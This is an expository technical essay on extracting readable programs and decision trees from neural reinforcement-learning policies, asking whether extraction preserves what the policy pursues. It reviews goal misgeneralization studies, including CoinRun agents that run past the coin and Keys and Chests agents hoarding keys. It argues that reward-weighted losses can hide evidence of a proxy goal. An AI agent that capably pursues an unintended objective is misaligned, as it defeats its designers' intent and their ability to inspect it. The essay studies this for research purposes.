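# Does Distilling a Neural Policy into Readable Code Preserve What the Policy Is Pursuing?

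## Policies, programs and what it means for a policy to pursue something

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. In deep reinforcement learning, that system is a neural network. The trained network may drive a simulated car or clear video game levels very well, but its behaviour depends on many numerical weights that nobody can read. Researchers therefore build decision trees, lists of rules or short programs that imitate the network and that a person can follow line by line. Such a translation may reproduce the network's recorded behaviour. It is harder to tell whether it also preserves what the network is pursuing, and the answer depends on what "pursuing" can mean for a neural network.

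### A small game

One example is a game on a board three squares wide and three high. A counter starts in the bottom-left square and a coin lies in the top-right one. On each turn the counter moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. Reaching the coin scores 10 points and ends the game.

The *state* is the situation at one moment: where the counter stands and where the coin lies. The *action* is the move. The *reward* is the number of points that each move earns, here 10 for the move that reaches the coin and 0 for every other. The *return* is the total reward over one play of the game (an episode), and it usually counts later rewards for less:

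$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The shortest route to the coin takes four moves, so with γ = 0.9 the best possible return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. One wasted move brings it down to 6.56. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, aims at a policy that maximises the expected return.

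Here are two policies for the board:

```
corner rule:  if column < 3: right
              else: up

coin rule:    if column < coin_column: right
              elif column > coin_column: left
              elif row < coin_row: up
              else: down
```

With the coin in the top-right corner, the two rules choose the same move on all eight squares where the counter can stand, and both earn 7.29 from the starting square. If the coin is in the top-left corner instead, the coin rule moves the counter straight up to collect it on the second move, for a return of 9. The corner rule moves the counter along the bottom and up the right-hand side, where it pushes against the top edge indefinitely and earns nothing. If the coin is in the bottom-middle square, the corner rule collects it on the first move, but only because that square is on the way to the corner.

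### Teachers and extracted programs

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. The *teacher* is the trained neural policy being imitated, which papers often call the oracle or the expert. The *extracted program* is the resulting tree, rule set, state machine or code. Saulières surveyed papers up to 2024 and counted 88 works that make a policy readable. In 34 of them, a readable model imitates an opaque one. The readable model is most often a decision tree (17 works) and is a program in only five. The other 54 works learn a readable policy directly, without a teacher.

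Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) present an early and much-cited example of extraction in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, then searched for a program whose outputs stayed close to the network's. The accelerator program is a few lines long and uses two of the 29 available sensors, the car's position relative to the track's axis and the engine speed. When the car is within 0.001 of the axis, a standard feedback controller pushes the engine speed towards 0.44 on the sensor's scale, and otherwise towards 0.40.

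The example shows several reasons to want a readable program. An engineer can see at once that it does not use 27 of the sensors, and can make the car drive more gently by lowering one number. A network's weights offer no obvious way to make such an edit. Symbolic tools can also prove statements about the program that hold for every input in a range, whereas a test drive covers only the inputs that happen to come up. Verma and colleagues checked several properties of their programs with off-the-shelf tools. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) adds that programs sometimes generalise better, and Verma and colleagues found that theirs transferred more easily than the network to tracks outside training.

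That last advantage is in tension with the others. A program that copes with a new track better than its teacher must be acting differently from its teacher there, so it is a poor guide to what the teacher would do. This hardly matters if the program replaces the network, but it matters a great deal if the network stays in use and the program is kept to explain it. In that case, what is found by inspecting the program or proved about it applies to the network only as far as the two match.

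### Three senses of "pursuing"

People who ask what a policy is pursuing may have any of three things in mind.

What a policy pursues can mean its training reward, the numerical signal that training maximised. This reward is a fact about the policy's history. On the small board, it is 10 points for the coin, whichever rule training produces.

Another is the behavioural objective, the goal that best explains what the policy does across environments, including ones outside its training. The corner rule's behavioural objective is to reach the top-right corner, although it was never rewarded for reaching corners. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, tie the idea to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. On this view, a behavioural objective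 is a description justified by how well it predicts behaviour. Similarly, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if it achieves that goal well there. They add that several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour, and that the model need not represent any of them internally.

In the remaining sense, a goal is a pattern in the network's activations that stands for a target and helps determine the action. The coin rule has something similar in its variables `coin_column` and `coin_row`, while the corner rule has no variable for the coin. Researchers usually look for such a pattern in a network with a probe, a small model trained to recover some quantity from the activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) measures behaviour and representation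 separately. It compares an agent's moves with an optimal policy, then uses probes to recover the goal's location and the agent's planned moves from its activations.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) questions whether the behavioural and internal senses pick out anything measurable. It takes the stock example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, and removes the cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit. The paper also points out that the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It concludes that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits the system. Comparing a program with its teacher is easier, because one can apply the same formal model to both and look for a difference. But one must still decide how specifically to describe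 a goal, since two policies may share a goal under a coarse description ("reach the far end") and differ under a finer one.

There is also evidence that behavioural objectives can be fairly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, 276 pairings in all, and recorded which object it reached first. Nothing in training had fixed these choices, yet a single score per object predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Agents' preference for the features of their first goal also persisted after the second stage of training, even when the second goal had none of those features. The latest training reward is therefore a poor guide to the behavioural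 objective, which reflects the whole training history. These experiments used toy mazes and small networks, and the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration that a policy can pursue something in one of these senses but not another uses CoinRun, a platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with monsters and other obstacles between them that kill the character on contact. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only reaching the coin earns a reward.

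Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agents received a reward of 10 for getting the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" called for the same behaviour throughout training. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in random reachable places. The agents still jumped gaps and dodged monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour held across ten random seeds.

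Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when an agent in a new environment earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". The reward R used in training is the intended objective, and the different reward R′ is the behavioural objective. The definition requires the agent to act capably because an incompetent failure, such as falling into the first pit, gives no evidence of a goal.

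To make this exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of one episode. Either an agent with some reward R produced it, or a "device" did, meaning a fixed policy d with no goal behind it:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt is greater than p_dev. Candidate goals can be ranked using the same quantities, since the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R). The researchers tried this on hand-built paths in a small grid. A path that went straight to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at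 random until it reached a memorised route had a probability of 0.0674. The researchers acknowledge that the sums are infeasible to compute in a game the size of CoinRun. There they proposed a goal, "move right", and tested it against rivals.

The share of coins the agents collected is misleading by itself, because a character that runs to the right bumps into many coins on the way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. Better survival alone may explain the gap of 3.63 percentage points. Shah and colleagues, who used a different training algorithm, made the coin invisible and found that their agent's reward hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues also ran an invisible-coin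 comparison, but their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a coin-blind policy would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

Langosco and colleagues trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 0 to 20% of the levels. Misgeneralization dropped sharply at just 2% and fell further with more randomisation. Langosco and colleagues show this in a graph without exact numbers, but a reader who commented on the 2021 post estimated that the drop at 2% was about threefold. The reader also noticed that agents got stuck or died more often as the share of randomised levels rose. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions, and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

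The 2% figure does not hold in general, however. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the true goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept following the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third, a share of about 1% was enough to prevent this.

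Their theory explains why rare exceptions have so little effect. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the two goals. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is at most α below the best. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average return is within some ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop at the proxy policy. The theorem establishes that misgeneralization is possible in that case, but does not determine whether a given network will misgeneralize.

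### What was inside the CoinRun network

Langosco and colleagues studied agents with two output branches, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the return still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. This suggests that the goal was to reach the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. If the actor was seeking the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. Instead, the actor carried on through the wall all 114 times it got that far, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before it. The reward was for the coin, the critic's estimate was highest near the wall, and the actor moved right, so each suggests a different goal for the same network.

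In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested indirectly whether a CoinRun agent represents the coin internally. They trained a second policy to decide, moment by moment, whether to let the agent act or hand over to an expert. A version that saw the game's image handed over 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. A version that saw only the agent's late-layer activations handed over 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. They infer that the agent's activations do not represent the coin.

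The behavioural result is solid, but the claim that the coin is wholly absent from the network is less certain. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, an earlier analysis of ordinary CoinRun had found a feature that responds to coins. When they moved the coins, the network still seemed sensitive to them in some way, but no single feature tracked them cleanly. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the earlier analysis, commented that the test levels also came from a slightly different version of the game, which complicates the comparison.

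### Four grades of preservation

An extracted program can match its teacher more or less deeply, and it helps to have names for the depths.

The weakest grade is *same return*, meaning that the program and teacher score equally well in the training environment. Policies with the same return can still behave differently. For example, a rule that moves the counter up to the edge and then right gets the same return as the corner rule from every square of the small board, but the two rules choose the same move on only four of the eight squares.

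The next grade is *same actions on sampled states*. An evaluator collects a set of states, usually by letting the teacher or the program play, and checks whether the two choose the same actions. Agreement on every state that comes up in play guarantees the same return, but 95% agreement does not, because one wrong jump can end a level. In practice, then, a program may do well on this grade and badly on the weaker one.

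The third grade, *same actions on unfamiliar states*, bears on the behavioural objective. Suppose a CoinRun network has learned to move right, and someone extracts a program from its play on ordinary levels. The program might be "move towards the coin", which would match the network on every sampled state but lead a reader to conclude, falsely, that the network seeks coins. It might equally be "move right", from which the reader would learn something true and worrying, much as rules extracted from a player of the video game Pong have exposed a wrong objective. Because both programs fit the sampled states, distinguishing them takes other levels, such as ones where the coin has been moved. Even a program that matched the network's actions everywhere would be consistent with more than one reward (doubling every reward, for instance, changes no choice), and a body of theory addresses which rewards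 fit a given policy.

The strongest grade is *same internal computation*, in which intermediate quantities in the program correspond to quantities in the network, and changing a quantity in the program has the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network. If a table of 72 entries, one for each placement of counter and coin, replaced the coin rule, no test of actions on the board would reveal the swap. But overwriting `coin_column` in the rule sends the counter to a different column, and the table has no entry for the target that could be changed in the same way. A claim that a policy represents a goal needs this grade of evidence, which is why researchers have looked for the target inside a maze-solving network. Distillation compares only outputs, so it does not favour a program that computes its answers the way the teacher does.

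## How a program is extracted from a neural policy, and what the extraction loss favours

An extraction method compares a program's behaviour with its teacher's, but it can weigh some differences more heavily than others. Its designers choose which states to compare the two on, how much to penalise a disagreement, and which of several candidate programs to keep. Readable programs are usually too small to copy the teacher everywhere, so these choices determine which parts of the teacher's behaviour the program reproduces.

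### Imitating the teacher on the student's own states

The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, records each state the teacher encounters during play and the action it takes there, then fits a program (called the *student* during fitting) to the record. The record contains only states that a competent player reaches, so once the student makes a mistake, it may enter a state the record does not cover, where further mistakes are likely.

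Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Let J be the expected total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the student's error rate on the states that the teacher visits. Then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because the student has about a Tε chance of making a first mistake in an episode, and an early mistake can spoil up to T later steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost can reach 10. In some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

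Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Let the teacher play, and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action, and fit the student to the labelled states.
3. Let the student play, and record the states that the student visits.
4. Label these with the action the teacher would have taken there, and add them to the collection.
5. Refit the student to the whole collection and go back to step 3.

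The procedure runs for a set number of rounds and returns the student that performs best in validation. The teacher can choose some of the actions in early rounds, while the student still performs poorly, but Ross and colleagues found that letting the student choose every action from the second round on often works best.

If ε now stands for the error rate on the student's own states, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. u is small when the teacher recovers quickly. With u = 2, the bound on the extra cost in the example falls from 10 to 0.2. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

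Ross and colleagues tested this in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. A simple linear controller learned from a person's steering. With behavioural cloning, recording more laps did not make the controller fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a bad position. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher always jumped over obstacles from some way off, so its record did not show what to do when pressed against one. The cloned player often got stuck in that position. DAgger added the situation to the training data, along with the teacher's response.

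Program extraction also needs data from the states that the programs themselves reach. When Verma and colleagues built racing programs from the teacher's states alone, twelve hours of search produced no program that could complete the race on either of two tracks. The search succeeded on both tracks when they included the programs' own states.

DAgger adds only states that the student can reach in the environment used for extraction. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the outcome as better alignment with the teacher "across the full range of encountered states". In ordinary CoinRun levels, a clumsy student falls into pits and runs into monsters, so DAgger collects the teacher's responses to those situations. The student never comes across a coin in the middle of a level. DAgger therefore helps the student handle situations it would otherwise get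 wrong, but it doesn't supply the states that would distinguish "reach the coin" from "move right".

### Putting a price on each mistake

Plain DAgger counts every disagreement with the neural policy as one error. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) wanted trees small enough for formal proofs, and found that DAgger grew much larger ones than necessary. Some mistakes lose the game and others make no difference, so the few nodes in a small tree should go toward preventing the mistakes that lose.

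Their method, VIPER, tells mistakes apart with the teacher's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the teacher from then on. V(s) is the return from following the teacher throughout. Each state gets the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the return at stake in the state, the difference between following the teacher and taking the worst possible action.

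VIPER adds a resampling step to DAgger's loop. The teacher plays in the first round, and the latest tree plays in each later round. VIPER adds the states visited to a collection, labelled with the teacher's actions. It then draws a new training set from the collection, picking states with probability proportional to w(s), and trains a decision tree on it. After the last round, it returns the tree that does best in cross-validation, though Bastani and colleagues do not specify how they measure this. For the video game Pong, they used 80 rounds of 10 games each.

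On the small board from the previous section, suppose the coin is in the top-right corner and the teacher follows the coin rule. From the starting square, the teacher earns 7.29. The worst move, into the edge, wastes a turn and reduces this to 6.56, so the weight is 0.73. On the square just below the coin, the teacher earns 10 and the worst move reduces this to 8.1, so the weight is 1.9. Other things being equal, VIPER would draw the second square about 2.6 times as often. The weight is the same whichever wrong move the student makes. At the start, going up instead of right loses no reward because that route is equally short, but it still counts as a mistake of weight 0.73.

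The weight stands in for an exact loss, V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), which is the return lost when the student π acts instead of the teacher for one step. Bastani and colleagues prove a lemma about it. If ℓ(π) is the average of this loss over the states that the student visits, then

$$T\,\ell(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\pi^*)$$

where π\* is the teacher and J is now the expected return with its sign reversed. The exact loss is therefore the shortfall in training reward, spread over the steps of the episode. A student that behaved quite differently from the teacher but earned the same would have a loss of zero. One that earned more would have a negative loss, which is better than a perfect copy could achieve.

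VIPER's weighted error is an upper bound on the exact loss. It equals w(s) where the student disagrees with the teacher and zero where they agree, so a perfect copy does get the best possible score. The main theorem concerns DAgger with these weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, one of the students it produces satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde O(1)$$

provided the number of rounds N is of the order of ℓ_max² T² log(1/δ). Here ε_N is the lowest average weighted error that any policy of the permitted kind achieves over the states from all N rounds, and ℓ_max is the largest possible loss in one state.

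In cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, one wrong push can drop the pole and lose all later reward. DAgger's u then grows with T, so its bound grows with T², even if the student never errs in the critical states where a wrong push would drop the pole. The bound for the weighted version grows only with T, as long as the student is accurate in those states. This bound limits how much return the student loses, but not how often it departs from the teacher in states where the choice of action has little effect on return. The proof also requires a convex loss, which decision trees do not have, so for trees the weighting is a heuristic.

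### Two policies on a row of squares

Bastani and colleagues construct an environment of adjustable size to show that counting errors and weighting them by the reward they lose can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, it can be a row of 19 squares with the counter starting in the middle. The right-hand end, nine moves away, holds a prize of 29.5. A prize of 30 lies below the row, reached by going eight squares left and then down. The left-hand end holds nothing. An episode lasts at most 30 steps, and any move that a square does not allow ends it.

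The teacher goes left and then down, for a return of 30. Suppose the only programs available are "always left" and "always right".

| Program | Moves that differ from the teacher's | Return | Exact loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 of 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Always right | 9 of 10 | 29.5 | 0.017 |

The program "always left" gets the one turn that matters wrong. The program "always right" makes nine wrong moves and loses half a point. Counting errors therefore favours "always left", while the exact loss favours "always right".

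This is a sound argument for weighting mistakes by the reward they lose if the aim is a good controller, but the resulting preference is backwards if the aim is to learn what the teacher is pursuing. "Always right" earns nearly all the available reward by walking to a different prize at the opposite end of the row, so a reader would conclude that the network was after that prize. "Always left" is incompetent, but it shows which way the network was heading.

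The reversal depends on using the exact loss. VIPER instead weights each square by the loss from the worst possible action. On every square where either program makes a mistake, some move ends the episode with nothing or leads to the empty end, so these squares all have the same weight, 30. The weighted error therefore again favours "always left", which makes one mistake while "always right" makes nine. The extractor would choose "always right" if it ran both programs and kept the one with the higher return.

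### What a small tree can leave out

Weighting states matters when the stakes vary from state to state, as in Pong. Bastani and colleagues gave their trees the ball's position and speed and the motion of the player's paddle. VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while plain DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues suggest that VIPER's trees are smaller because they prioritize accuracy in critical states.

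Both methods take every label from the teacher. The training reward enters VIPER only through the weights, which push a small tree's errors towards states where the teacher's choice hardly affects the return. A 127-node tree that scores almost as well as one with 3,459 nodes probably omits many distinctions that the larger tree draws. Bastani and colleagues compared the trees by score and not by agreement, so how much behaviour was lost is unknown. Some of the lost behaviour may have been informative in a program meant to explain the network, because behaviour that makes no difference to the training reward can still be evidence about a goal.

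A more serious problem follows from the formula for the weights, although Bastani and colleagues did not test for it. When no reward is negative, w(s) cannot exceed V(s), the return the teacher collects from state s onwards. A teacher that misgeneralises its goal collects little reward in a new environment, so the weights are small in the environments that reveal its behavioural objective.

If the teacher on the small board follows the corner rule and the coin is in the top-left corner, the teacher never collects the coin from any square. V(s) is therefore zero everywhere, the worst action also earns zero, and all eight squares have weight zero. Even if a careful extractor collected states from games with the coin in the top-right corner and games with it in the top-left, VIPER, given exact values, would never draw a state from the top-left games. The tree would learn only from games in which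 the corner rule and the coin rule choose the same moves, so it could end up following either rule. Plain DAgger would keep the top-left games and could distinguish the two rules.

CoinRun has the same structure. Once an agent has run past a misplaced coin for good, its remaining return is zero, so if the values are exact, the extraction loss gives zero weight to every jump it makes on its way to the end of the level. Those skilful jumps are the evidence that the agent is pursuing something other than the coin.

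### Weights from the teacher's probabilities, or from a critic

Many teachers, such as networks trained by policy-gradient methods, have no Q-function. These networks output a probability for each action, and VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability, log π\*(s, a), in place of Q(s, a). This substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where action probabilities are proportional to the exponential of Q, so differences between log-probabilities equal differences between Q-values.

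Each state's weight becomes the difference in log probability between the teacher's most likely action and its least likely one. If the teacher gives three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 in one state, the difference is about 4.6. If it gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in another, the difference is about 0.29, so the first state counts about sixteen times as much.

The log-probability version avoids the pull towards the training reward because its weights depend on how decisively the teacher chooses. The training reward affects them only through its influence on the teacher. If a CoinRun agent ran confidently past a misplaced coin, the states it visited would keep high weights until the end of the level. Log-probabilities therefore look safer for finding out what a teacher pursues, though a network can also be nearly certain about a move that doesn't matter.

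The critic of an actor-critic teacher is another possible source of weights. In the CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues studied, the critic assigned high value to the end wall, while the actor simply moved right. They conclude that the actor and critic have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different patterns from the same training. They add that an actor could misgeneralise this way even if its critic had learned the true values.

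Langosco and colleagues did not extract any programs, so applying their result to extraction is an inference. Suppose someone distilled that agent and used its critic to weight the states. (The critic estimates only V, so the extractor would have to simulate each action to obtain Q.) The labels would reflect the actor's goal of moving right, while the weights would reflect the critic's goal of reaching the wall. States beyond the wall, which the critic values less, would probably get little weight, yet those states show that the actor is not trying to reach the wall. The program would be most accurate where the two goals call for the same behaviour, and a reader might attribute the critic's goal to the actor.

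This mismatch cannot arise in the same way for a deep Q-network, such as the teacher Bastani and colleagues used for Pong. Such a network has no separate actor and takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the labels and the weights both come from the same Q-values.

### Searching for programs and choosing by return

A decision tree grows one split at a time, but a program with arithmetic and nested conditions needs a search. Verma and colleagues call theirs Neurally Directed Program Search. It starts from a *sketch*, a grammar that restricts the form of the program. For the racing game, the sketch allowed conditions on the sensors and, inside each branch, a standard feedback controller with adjustable numbers. The search then proceeds as follows:

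1. The teacher drives a lap, which supplies a first set of sensor histories and the teacher's actions.
2. The method lists templates that the sketch permits, shorter ones first, with the numbers left blank. It fills in the numbers by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try, so that each program's outputs come close to the teacher's.
3. It runs the resulting pool of good imitators in the simulator and starts from the one with the highest reward.
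4. The current program drives a lap, and the teacher's actions for the sensor readings on that lap join the collection.
5. Among programs of similar structure, the method moves to the one closest to the teacher, by the sum of the differences between their outputs over all the histories.
6. It measures the new program's reward. When the reward stops rising, it returns the previous program.

*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes the local search as optimising a mixture of action agreement and return. The pseudocode of Verma and colleagues uses the two measures separately. Each step is chosen by closeness to the teacher, while reward is used to choose the starting point and to determine when to stop.

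Verma and colleagues write that ordinary imitation learning tries to match the demonstrations, whereas their search uses the teacher only as a guide to the program with the highest reward. The search needs a guide because the reward can change erratically between similar programs, which makes it hard to search on directly. Without a teacher, the search found no program that could finish the race on the harder of the two tracks. PROPEL, a successor from 2019, also adjusts the network. According to Rajabpour and colleagues, it trains the teacher so that it does not become too different from what the programs can express. A close match between program and teacher is then partly a result of how the teacher was trained, so it is weaker evidence about a network that nobody trained with a program in mind.

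INTERPRETER, the method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), also chooses by return, but it extracts trees. It collects 10,000 steps of play in each of ten rounds. It uses VIPER-style weighting if the actions are discrete and a Q-function is available, and plain DAgger otherwise. It ignores features that never change and allows tests that compare two features. After the last round, it evaluates the ten trees in the environment, keeps the one with the highest return and translates it into Python.

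The tree is translated into code mechanically. Each test becomes an `if`–`else` statement and each leaf a `return` statement, and a clean-up step then merges redundant branches. A tree with the single test "column < 3" and the leaves "right" and "up" would become the corner rule. The code does what the tree did, so any change to the objective happened before this translation.

With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or outscored their teachers on six of eight Atari games. In simulated robotics, they matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control the Walker2d and Hopper robots. On the classic control tasks and three of the Atari games, programs with as few as 16 nodes beat the teacher, so they cannot have been exact copies of it.

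Selecting programs by return could remove evidence of what an agent is pursuing. In Keys and Chests, another game that Langosco and colleagues studied, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The agents trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless to them. Langosco and colleagues describe the behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. A program that skipped the surplus keys would open the last chest sooner than one that copied the agent faithfully, and so earn a slightly higher discounted return. An extractor that ran both programs in these mazes and kept the one with the higher return would discard the faithful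 program and the evidence that the agent was after keys.

Selection may have more influence than the weights. Kohler and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted DAgger and found hardly any difference. On Atari Pong, trees of a given size scored about the same with either method, which contradicts Bastani and colleagues' earlier result. Kohler and colleagues offer several possible reasons: the Q-values may have been poor estimates, their trees could compare two features in one test, and they limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. If weighting makes so little difference in general, the training reward affects the result mainly when the extractor chooses among candidate programs.

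### Adding fidelity to the objective

Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that existing methods pursue reward at the expense of fidelity throughout. In VIPER's case this is somewhat overstated, because VIPER penalises only disagreements with the teacher. Their criticism is fairer as a description of how the penalties are distributed. They propose to score the student by

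$$U_t(s) - \eta\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

where U_t(s) is the return from time t onwards. The squared term compares the probabilities that the teacher π and the student π̃ give to the same action. The coefficient η sets the price of a departure from the teacher, so a student that behaves differently has to earn enough extra return to pay for it.

The method applies this penalty when it evaluates a program, and keeps a new program only if it scores higher than the old one. It stores up to ten programs at a time and ranks them by repeated small tests. The penalty therefore affects which programs are selected, which would otherwise depend only on return.

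Liu and colleagues tested the method on three battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. One, called 3m, is a small battle with six units in all. In 8m the player commands eight marines. In 2s_vs_1sc, two weak units have to cooperate against a strong one. On that last task, what Liu and colleagues call VIPER's success rate of explanation fell to about 40%. They report exact figures for the other two battles:

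| Student | Agreement, 3m | Wins, 3m | Agreement, 8m | Wins, 8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER, tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Fidelity-induced, tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Fidelity-induced, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The 3m results fit the argument about weights. VIPER's trees won as often as DAgger's, though their agreement with the teacher was nearly six percentage points lower. The 8m results do not fit. VIPER's trees agreed with the teacher as often as DAgger's but won almost no games, so weighting mistakes by how much they reduce the return evidently does not guarantee a high return either. Liu and colleagues think that VIPER discards too many samples in complex battles and so learns too little about rare situations.

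The fidelity term helped a great deal on 3m, where agreement and wins both rose, so faithfulness and performance can improve together. On 8m it added less than three points of agreement, and the type of student made a much larger difference. A support vector machine, which is harder to read than a tree, agreed with the teacher about as often as VIPER's tree did but won 78.8% of its games instead of 0.7%. When a student disagrees with its teacher on almost a quarter of the states, its win rate can depend heavily on which states those are.

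Liu and colleagues measured agreement between the student and the teacher over games of the battle the student had trained on. Their penalty makes a program copy the teacher more closely in familiar situations, but their tests do not show whether it would also follow the teacher in unfamiliar ones.

At least one recent method still selects programs by return. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from teachers with continuous actions, such as the force on a joint. It fits the rules to the teacher's actions by squared error, without Q-values, so the training reward does not affect how heavily a mistake is penalised. It also groups similar states into clusters and samples evenly from them, so that the states the teacher visits most often don't dominate the fit. Each round of DAgger adds the states where the rules and the teacher differ significantly. But the loop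 ends when performance stops improving or the actions agree, and the paper reports the best-performing rule set from a range of sizes. Although one method can't establish what the whole field does, it shows that an extractor can leave the reward out of the fitting loss and still use it to select the program.

Across nine control tasks, a lower imitation error did not always bring a higher return, because small deviations build up over an episode into different trajectories. Choosing the program that performs best can therefore mean discarding the one that imitates the neural policy most closely.

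## What the program's language leaves out

An extractor can only pick a program that its language allows, however it scores the candidates. A domain-specific language fixes which features a program may read, which operators it may apply to them and which control structures may join the parts. Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, is a common test case. A Karel program can check whether the next cell is clear or whether a marker lies on the current one, and it can use loops and conditions. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that these checks define what the agent can observe. They do not include the robot's coordinates, so "go to the top-right corner" has to be written as something like "walk until blocked, turn left, walk until blocked".

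A language can also add an objective that the teacher network may not have. The racing programs described earlier switch between feedback controllers, and a feedback controller always has a target value. Every program in that language therefore contains something that looks like a goal, such as "push the engine speed towards 0.44", whatever the network was doing.

### The representation gap

Researchers call a program class's inability to represent the teacher's policy the *representation gap*. One way to put a number on it is to take the best program in the class Π and ask how often it still disagrees with the teacher π_T on states drawn from some distribution D:

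$$\text{gap}(\Pi, D) = \min_{p \in \Pi} \Pr_{s \sim D}\big[p(s) \neq \pi_T(s)\big]$$

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, attribute the gap to the large difference between the policies that networks and programs can express. Networks and programs may differ in the information available to them or in the operators they can use.

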